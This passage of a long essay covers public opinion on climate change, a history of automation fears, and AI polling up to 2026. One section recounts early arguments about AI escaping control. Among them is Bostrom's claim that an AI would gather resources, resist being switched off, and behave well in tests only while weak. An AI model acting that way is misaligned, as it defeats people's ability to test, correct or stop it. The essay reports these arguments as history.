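| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 53% |
| Worry | 0.05, possibly zero | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

The message changed people's own beliefs only about an eighth to a fifth as much as it changed their perception of scientific agreement, and it changed their support for policy little, if at all. The samples were not representative, but the message worked best on people who knew least about the consensus, including those on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists, and it did not make them more skeptical.

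The links from belief to worry to policy support also rest on correlations. Experimenters randomly assign who sees the message, so they know what it causes, but they don't randomly assign whose worry increases. Someone who becomes more worried and more favorable to a carbon tax may be responding to the tone of the survey. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) raises the same doubt. In that experiment, misinformation lowered people's estimates of the consensus, their beliefs, their worry and their support for action. Support fell at least as clearly as worry did, although the model places it further down the chain, so misinformation probably reduced it by some more direct route.

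The effect of a consensus message is also not permanent. The 2018 article *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which a skeptical video, or a news report that gave skeptics disproportionate space, lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Outside the laboratory, people hear both consensus and skeptical messages, often from politicians.

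### Taking cues from politicians

Few voters can check a climate model, but most know which politicians they trust. An *elite cue* is a signal from a prominent figure that people use to form their own opinion. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement that called for action on climate change. In 2011, while running for the Republican presidential nomination, he disowned the advertisement. A Republican who followed Gingrich's lead would have changed position without learning anything new about the climate.

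Robert Brulle and his colleagues measured the importance of such cues in 2012. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and tested which of several influences moved with it. Elite cues, such as statements and votes in Congress, and the state of the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but it largely followed the other two. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

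Nine years provide only 36 quarters of data, which is not much for separating so many causes. Politicians also watch the polls, so some of their statements may have followed public opinion. Still, the result fits the contrast with the ozone debate, in which leaders on the right had supported action. By 2023, about six in ten Democrats told Pew that climate change should be a top priority, compared with little more than one in ten Republicans.

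In a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Kahan and his colleagues tested whether people who knew more science disagreed less about climate change, as would be expected if Republicans doubted it because they knew too little. About 1,500 Americans took quizzes on scientific facts and on reasoning with numbers, then rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly *less* concerned. Among people who valued equality and community, higher scorers saw somewhat more risk, but among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, they saw less. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers.

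Kahan argues that a person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate but may lose him friends, so he benefits from using his abilities to defend his group's position. A simpler explanation is possible, since people who know more science probably also follow politics more closely and so know better what their own side thinks. A single survey can't separate these explanations because it doesn't follow the same people as they learn more. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were also more polarized over evolution and stem cells, but they found little sign of this for GM food or nanotechnology. Neither of those had become a partisan issue, which suggests that knowledge increases polarization mainly on issues where politicians already disagree.

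Information can still change beliefs despite this polarization. In the 2025 experiment *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, participants expected news articles to have little persuasive effect, and skeptics predicted that the articles would push them further away. The articles instead moved skeptics' beliefs toward the science by more than 0.2 standard deviations. But overall support for climate policy, intended behavior and donations of real money did not change.

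### What people think their neighbors think

Researchers have also looked for pluralistic ignorance about climate change. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) had the polling firm Ipsos ask 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They took the true figures from that year's national polls by a Yale University program, which had also hired Ipsos and described the policies in the same words. If a description was slanted in a policy's favor, it should therefore have raised both the estimates and the support measured in the polls.

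| Opinion | Americans who hold it | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| For a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% |
| For wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| For a "Green New Deal" | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low on each question. The gap was smaller for a fourth policy, a requirement for all electricity to be renewable by 2035. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats' estimates were also below half. In every state, people guessed at least 20 points too low on average, and they were no more accurate about their own state. People with doctorates were barely more accurate than people who had not finished high school. Regular Fox News viewers were further off than other people, and public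 radio listeners were somewhat closer, though these audiences may have differed in other ways.

Fewer people may vote for a carbon tax than support one in a survey, so these numbers may not show that a large majority wanted one without knowing it. In 2016 voters in the Democratic-leaning state of Washington considered a carbon tax that would have paid for cuts in other taxes, much like the one in the survey. About 59% voted against it, after a campaign in which some environmental groups also opposed it. The 41% in favor is closer to what Americans guess about each other's support than to what they tell pollsters about their own. People may underestimate how many others would support an idea in a survey but be fairly realistic about how many would vote for it.

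In the largest study of this kind, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk used the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022 to ask people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The poll then asked them to estimate how many of 100 other respondents in their country would be willing. The study included close to 130,000 interviews in 125 countries, which are home to 92% of the world's population, according to IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey* page.

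Worldwide, 69% said that they would give the money, but on average people guessed that 43% would. People guessed too low in every country. The economists told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, that most people were willing to pay in 114 countries, but that in 110 countries most people thought the willing were a minority. Willingness was lower in rich countries, at 48% in Britain and the United States compared with 83% in Bangladesh. Of all respondents, 86% said that others in their country should try to fight global warming.

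This is the best available measurement of the fifth test for any technology, but it covers only part of Bicchieri's definition of a norm. The guess about 100 others is close to an empirical expectation, except that it concerns what people say they would do. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), by the same economists, measured the normative expectation in the United States. It found that 79% of Americans thought people should try to fight global warming. The average guess was 61%, so people on average underestimated the share but still recognized that it was a majority.

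Officials also misjudge the public. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) sent the income question to 6,074 German politicians and received 1,599 answers, some perhaps from the politicians' staff. These answers put Germans' willingness 29 points below what Germans reported in an online survey and 56 points below what they had told Gallup by telephone. Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* describes a similar error among delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly, who did about as badly as the general public.

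The two German samples, answering the same question, must have differed by about 27 points, as much as the worldwide gap between willingness and expectation. Some people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they would give nothing, and the surveys took place in different years. Either way, "actual" willingness isn't a fixed quantity, so this whole line of research can't simply mark people's guesses as wrong by comparing them with it.

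### Saying and doing

Kevin Tiede and his colleagues also checked what people did. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes their five surveys in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% did so when given the chance. Participants guessed that 34% had said yes, which was almost right, and that 23% had donated, which was far too high.

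Tiede's explanation is that people make the same kind of error about any large group. Unsure of the truth, they mix what they know with a general expectation, so they guess too low for common things and too high for rare ones. The figures from that survey fit a simple rule:

guess = ⅓ × true share + ⅔ × 32.5%

Any two pairs of numbers will fit some rule of this form, so the fit alone proves nothing. But the rule also predicts that people will guess about 45% when the true share is 69%, and people in the 125 countries guessed 43%. For the American carbon tax, it predicts 44%, while people guessed 37%. A general habit of estimation could therefore explain about three-quarters of the carbon tax error, and politics or the news may explain the rest. This is a rough calculation across different countries and questions. Even if it is right, a worried voter still thinks she belongs to a minority.

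### Does it help to tell them?

If people hold back because they underestimate others, telling them the true figures looks like a simple remedy. Andre and his co-authors tried it in April 2021 with 6,000 Americans. Each divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, knowing that the researchers would carry out some participants' decisions, chosen at random. People who first learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 more than the control group, a rise of 4.7%. People who learned that 79% think one should try gave $16 more, or 6.3%. Support for climate policies rose too, and the effects were largest among skeptics.

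Later experiments have been mostly disappointing. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens believed that human activity was changing the climate. The 3,653 participants became no more willing to change how they lived and gave climate policy no higher priority. They may have become slightly more willing to voice their opinions to strangers.

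Participants did take in the figures. In a follow-up in Brazil, those who saw the true number raised their estimates by about 11 points. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports that Germans who had underestimated public support still remembered the correction two weeks later, but that their own beliefs, policy preferences and intentions had not changed. They had at first thought climate policies more feasible, but that effect had faded.

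Experiments that measured effort or money give similar results. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 16,089 people in 42 countries. Some guessed what percentage of people in their country considered climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure. Afterward everyone could do up to eight pages of tedious number-sorting, and each page paid for a tree. Seeing the real figure had no significant overall effect on belief, policy support, willingness to share information or trees planted. A different message said that most people were reducing their emissions and invited readers to join in. It made them more willing to post on social media but reduced the sorting they did for trees by about a third of a page per person.

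In Tiede's experiments, people who learned that 68% of others were willing to give to WWF were more likely to say they would give too, but their donations did not rise. The preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, concludes that the misperception may be "less consequential than previously thought."

Sample size partly explains why Andre and his co-authors found an effect when the others didn't. A rise of 5% is hard to detect in a small sample, so some of the null results are compatible with theirs. Sample size doesn't explain the null result of the tree experiment, where the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 1%. But the tasks and messages also differed. It is easier to give away part of a windfall that one will probably never receive than to sort numbers for several minutes or give up 1% of one's income. The successful messages described what Americans do or think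 people should do, while the tree experiment described what people believe about the climate.

A correction can also discourage people who had been too optimistic. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) told some of their 1,587 American participants how many voters supported a carbon tax, then let everyone divide $10 between themselves and a group that campaigns for one. The information did not significantly change donations overall. It did not raise donations among people who had guessed too low, but it lowered them among people who had guessed too high. The problem is worse for campaigners who want to publicize what people actually do, because the share who act may be only 4%.

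The same experiment did find one clear gain. Participants named the smallest payment they would accept to join a video call about climate policy with another supporter of their own party, and those who had learned the true level of support for the tax asked for less. Along with the small effect in 11 countries, this suggests that people become more willing to talk, even if not to pay, when they discover that others share their view.

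None of these experiments created common knowledge. Each participant read a number alone on a screen, like the villagers in Chwe's example who heard the radio soap opera at home, and had no reason to think the neighbors had read it too. The psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu, who was not involved in Tiede's research, told Milligan that people may need to experience a norm directly, and that visible behavior may spread better than private donations.

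The spread of rooftop solar panels in California supports her suggestion. Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham estimated in 2012 that each new installation there raised the probability of another in the same zip code by 0.78 percentage points. They tried to control for the similar incomes, roofs and salesmen that neighbors often have. But panels also cut electricity bills, so a household that copies its neighbor may be doing so to save money rather than to follow a norm.

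## Automation and artificial intelligence before ChatGPT, 1930–2022

Workers can easily see a new machine on the factory floor, and they often know whose job it replaced. From the late 1920s, Americans debated in public whether machines would leave them without work. Mathematicians, philosophers and a few engineers had a much smaller debate about whether machines might become more capable than people and escape human control. The two debates rarely overlapped before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

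### The march of the machine, 1928–1940

People feared that machines would take their jobs even before the Depression. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* quotes a *New York Times* headline from February 1928, "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands." In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) told readers that they would soon hear a great deal about *technological unemployment*, which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it only "a temporary phase of maladjustment."

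In *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, Bix (2000) shows how the fear that machines would eliminate jobs grew during the Depression, and how business leaders, scientists and engineers answered it with advertisements, speeches and World's Fair exhibits. Excerpts on the blog Econlib describe a cotton planter who bought tractors and then got rid of 130 of his 160 sharecropping families. They also describe a contractor who outraged local people by finishing a road with heavy machinery and eight men, while a similar site nearby employed forty men with shovels.

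In the 1930 census, only 10,651 of the 3,633,896 returns that reported unemployment, about 0.3%, gave new machinery as the reason. Younger (1939), in *Machine Tools*, used this figure to defend machines on behalf of the American Society of Tool Engineers, whose members made their living from them. But the census took place in April 1930, before most of the job losses, and it recorded only causes that workers could see. A worker whose employer closed after being undercut by a better-equipped rival would probably have blamed slack trade. The economist Meredith Givens, whom Bix quotes, thought mechanization might account for 10% to 15% of joblessness at most.

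Nobody knows how many Americans shared the fear, because national polls began only in the mid-1930s. President Roosevelt (1940) addressed it in his *Annual Message to the Congress* that January, when he spoke of the task of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away." The war soon made workers scarce, and Bix writes that labor-saving machines, which had looked like a threat in the Depression, came to be seen as a virtue.

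### The "Triple Revolution" and the commission, 1964–1966

D. S. Harder, a Ford executive, coined the word *automation* in 1946, according to a book review from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The word seems to have frightened people more than the machines did. A speech defending automation on the website of the free-market foundation FEE cites a poll of more than a thousand factory workers. The workers favored more "new and improved machines" by about three to one but opposed more "automation" by three to two.

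In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution." The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had earlier warned about fallout, and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in *cybernation*, meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The argument about cybernation had four steps:

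1. Most people acquire the right to consume by holding a job.
2. Cybernated machines can produce almost without limit, and they need less and less human labor.
3. People who lose their jobs to machines can buy little, so firms produce less than they could, and other workers lose their jobs too.
4. The usual ways of raising demand can't keep up, so a permanently poor and jobless class will form in the midst of potential abundance.

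The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, it proposed public works, cheap housing and training an additional 100,000 teachers a year. The committee also sent its memorandum to the leaders of Congress, and the trade magazine *Advertising Age* printed the full text. Life's *Own the Machine* (1964) described the signers as "far-out thinkers."

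That August, Congress established a national commission on automation "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment," as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books put it. Unemployment was then about 5%. It had fallen to 3.8% by the time the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

The report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) explained the fall with simple arithmetic. Unemployment drops only when

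growth in output > growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force – decline in average hours worked.

From 1953 to 1960, output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission therefore concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and that weak demand had caused the earlier unemployment.

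This was good evidence against the fourth step of the memorandum. Tax cuts had raised demand, and people whom the committee had expected to stay idle had found work. Spending on the Vietnam War also helped, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Congress had also asked the commission only about the next ten years, so it could ignore machines that might one day do almost everything.

The commissioners noted that coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and they recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Five of the commission's 14 members, including the union leader Walter Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency. But by 1966, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics review, the country's attention had shifted to Vietnam and inflation.

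### Everybody else's job

McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" that gripped the press and the public in the mid-1960s. It is doubtful that the public panicked, however. In a 1965 Harris poll, only 8% of Americans said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

People may have feared for the country's jobs but not for their own, as many did later. The following figures come from Marist, Bowman and O'Neil's review of old polls, and Fortune's *Robots Are Coming for Someone Else's Job, Americans Say* (2017), which reports a Pew Research Center survey.

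| Year | Opinion | Share of those asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | Automation threatens me at work | 8% |
| 1982 | More robots and automation will reduce employment in the long run | 54% |
| 1982 | I would resist more automation in my workplace | 68% |
| 2017 | Robots will take over many human jobs in the coming decades | 77% |
| 2017 | Robots will take over my job | 30% |
| 2017 | Technology is likely to eliminate my job within five years | 13% |

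By 2017 most Americans had heard of the idea that machines might do many human jobs. The Pew Research Center (2017) put the share at 85%, although only 24% had heard "a lot" about it. Yet few workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete. Their share stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023).

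The high figures for 1982 came during a deep recession, when unemployment was close to 10%. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observes that such worries have often appeared when growth was slowing. The pattern also fits the 1930s and the early 1960s, and it helps explain why the fears receded. Most people judged the threat by how easily they and their neighbors could find work, and each time the labor market recovered before anyone had settled the argument about whether machines would replace workers.

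Those recoveries made later warnings less credible, mainly to economists. In a blog post about the same research, Mokyr and Vickers contrasted rising living standards with predictions of calamity that had largely failed. Anyone who said the next machines would be different had to address that record. Ordinary people seem to have been less persuaded by it. In American surveys from 1983 onward, many continued to disagree that computers and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated.

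### Machines that might not obey

Warnings that machines might take control came from a few people, several of whom knew one another. In May 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said on BBC radio's Third Programme that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He thought the danger remote, but close enough to cause anxiety. In a talk in Manchester that year, he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The Third Programme was a highbrow service with a small audience, and the Manchester talk was not published until after his death.

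Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained in *Science* in 1960 how people might lose control of machines. Machines act much faster than people, so a machine may finish doing something its operators don't want before they realize what it is doing. The operators therefore need to be sure in advance that the purpose they gave it is the one they really have. The sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem had not made sure of this when he ordered a broom to fetch water. Wiener's evidence included a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions. His reply did not answer Wiener's point that programmers can state their intentions badly.

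Wiener was one of the few people who took part in both arguments. In 1949 he wrote to Reuther, the union leader who later sat on the commission, to warn that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment.

In 1965, while the commission was holding its monthly meetings, the statistician I. J. Good published an article in *Advances in Computers*, a specialist annual. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an *intelligence explosion*. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good, who was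 mostly hopeful about such machines, remarked that hardly anybody outside science fiction made this point.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because they could copy themselves. He proposed that scientists give up research that was too dangerous. Newspapers around the world discussed the article, but Joy had no organization behind him, and the attention faded.

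The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these concerns into a systematic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off would usually help it achieve that goal. While the machine is weak, behaving well may also help it, so good behavior in tests does not prove that it is safe. The book reached a *New York Times* bestseller list, and the businessman Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter.

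In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organization concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including leading AI researchers. The mildly worded letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls," and did not mention extinction. It made safety work more respectable for researchers but did not call for any action from ordinary readers.

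### Why so few people joined in

Until the 2010s, the danger these people described had not harmed anyone. Steamboat boilers had exploded within sight of towns, and tractors had displaced families whom their neighbors knew. Machines that could outwit people did not yet exist, so they could not cause a focusing event. Musk told American governors in 2017 that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Wiener's argument implied that by the time such an event occurred, it might be too late to respond.

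Millions of people had nevertheless seen machines turn on their makers in films. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), on which Good was an adviser, is about a computer that kills astronauts to protect its mission, which is close to Wiener's concern. *The Terminator* (1984) is about armed robots that hate people, and newspapers often illustrated articles on Bostrom with pictures of them. Science fiction may have helped people to picture the ozone hole, which scientists had measured. It probably made the danger from AI harder to take seriously, because most people had met the idea only in films about robots and so regarded it as fiction.

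Many AI researchers also ridiculed the subject. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following January, a Washington think tank gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the machine-breakers of 1811, to "alarmists" about AI. Researchers had some reason to distrust the warnings, which depended on predictions similar to ones that had already failed. AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much and then lost their funding. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

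### Whether to tell the public

The nuclear scientists of 1945 had gone straight to the public. People who worried about AI were much less sure that they should. They and others gave four main reasons for restraint:

- **Hype.** Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization close to many of the worried, argued in 2017 that complicated ideas lose their meaning when they spread through the mass media. He preferred books and long conversations.
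- **A race.** Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in 2013 in which rival teams skimp on safety in order to finish first. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that even talking about an AI race could help to start one.
- **Polarization.** Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that companies or politicians could use doubt about superintelligence as a political weapon, as others had used doubt about climate science.
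- **Poor policy.** A panel of experts assembled by Stanford University, who did not think AI an imminent threat to humanity, wrote in 2016 that poorly informed regulation could stifle useful work or drive it abroad.

There was also a social reason why people worried about AI had so seldom called for slowing it down. In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, discussed their wish not to make enemies of AI researchers as one of the reasons.

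Others wanted a public debate. In the *Independent* in May 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued for preparing early. They wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on. Musk wanted political pressure, and told the governors that it would be too late to start regulating after a disaster. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark, a physicist who had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, argued that because AI might change everybody's future, everybody should help decide what kind of future they wanted.

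The disagreement depended largely on who would respond to an alarm. The best evidence is the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, which supports the fear of a race. Sam Altman and Musk both believed the warning, and they helped to start a new competitor. Altman had praised Bostrom's book and publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

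But they had learned of the danger from a book and from conversations among well-connected people, the quieter channels that Vaughan later recommended. Restraint toward the general public mostly kept the message from people who could only vote, since those with the money to build the technology heard it anyway. A public campaign in 2015 might still have failed, since even the atomic scientists, who could point to real bombs, failed to worry much of the public.

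### The first measurements

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered their survey. The survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." On average the researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The survey asked other participants when every occupation would be automated. This should happen at about the same time, but their 50% date was 122 years away. The inconsistency makes the dates a poor guide to the future and suggests that researchers had no settled view of it.

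The median researcher put the chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5%. The survey also described Russell's argument that a highly capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. Most researchers took the danger more seriously than the jokes about Mars implied, but gave it low priority. If they believed that their colleagues all found it laughable, this was pluralistic ignorance, but nobody had asked them what they thought their colleagues believed.

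Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published the first detailed survey of American attitudes toward AI in January 2019. YouGov had interviewed 2,000 adults for it in June 2018. Of these, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that outperform the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Support for developing it was narrower, with 31% in favor and 27% against. About a third expected its effects to be bad on balance, including the 12% of all respondents who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction."

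GovAI's *Trend across time*, a chapter of the survey report, extended the earlier surveys' question about jobs. It asked respondents whether they agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate." Some saw no time frame and others saw one of 10, 20 or 50 years, chosen at random, but this made no significant difference to the answers. More people disagreed than agreed, and the share who disagreed was similar to that in the earlier surveys. But agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, and "don't know" had risen by 18. The earlier surveys were by telephone and asked about "computers and factory automation," so differences in method and wording may partly explain the changes.

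The same chapter reports that the median American gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. The public thus expected it much sooner than the researchers did, even allowing for the easier definition. But many respondents probably chose a number near 50% because they had no idea, since people who really believed in even odds of such a change within a decade would presumably have talked about it a great deal. The survey also had no question about what people thought other Americans believed, so it can't show whether anyone expected others to take AI seriously.

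Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and 738 researchers answered.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% |

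The researchers' expectations had barely changed in six years, but many more of them wanted work on safety. Only about a fifth of those contacted had answered each survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The new survey also showed how unstable such estimates were. One group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen.

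## What the public and specialists think about AI, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and pollsters have asked about AI regularly since. By the fall of 2026, most Americans expected AI to change the way they live. About half said they were more concerned than excited about it, but hardly any named it as the country's most important problem.

### Awareness and belief

Familiarity with AI has grown quickly. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center quizzed Americans on six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations, and three in ten recognized all six. The share who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November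 2025.

People also believe that a transition is coming. In a Fox News poll (*Voters expect AI to transform our lives*) of 1,004 registered voters from around the start of March 2026, 53% said AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Another 34% expected some change. Yet 53% of the same voters said AI was not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives. Many of them expected a transition they had hardly felt, whereas ordinary people in the 1790s, if Wrigley is right, had not noticed the one they were living through. But it is easy to agree that AI will change things, and the question did not specify what would change.

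In June 2026, 71% of Americans predicted that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). As in earlier decades, far fewer feared for their own jobs, but that share is rising. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier and above the 13% to 17% that Gallup recorded from 2017 to 2021.

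### The parties change places

Every year Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
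| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Overall concern about AI jumped in the first year after ChatGPT's release, then stayed roughly level because it rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten points among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

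Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in their concern about human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives' concern about extinction barely changed despite three years of warnings, while their concern about AI in daily life fell.

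Democrats and Republicans may have diverged on whether AI was advancing too quickly mainly in the summer of 2026. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The change of pollster could explain part of the wider gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

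The Fox poll complicates this account. In early March, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Perhaps conservatives became calmer over the next six months. They may also fear losing control to machines without expecting to be killed by them, a fear that the word "extinction" does not cover.

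AI still divides Americans much less than climate change does. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI, as did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, which leaves many people without a party's position to follow.

### Six polls in sixteen days

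In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Six polls followed between September 13 and 28. Opinion had little time to change between them, so comparing them shows how much question wording matters.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the first poll, which the London firm Public First carried out for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The other two in the table are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for which YouGov conducted the interviews, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

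| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain," 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20, 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry |
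| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Headlines reported that 63% of Americans in the Politico poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's feared for humanity. Those totals include people who chose the mild middle answers, "moderate" and "somewhat." Without them, the shares fall to 37% and 38%. Fox's March poll of voters offered no middle answer, and respondents split 52% to 47% between "very" and "not very." Together, the three polls suggest that somewhat more than a third of Americans are strongly worried about humanity's survival or independence, and that roughly another third will say they are worried if the question makes it easy.

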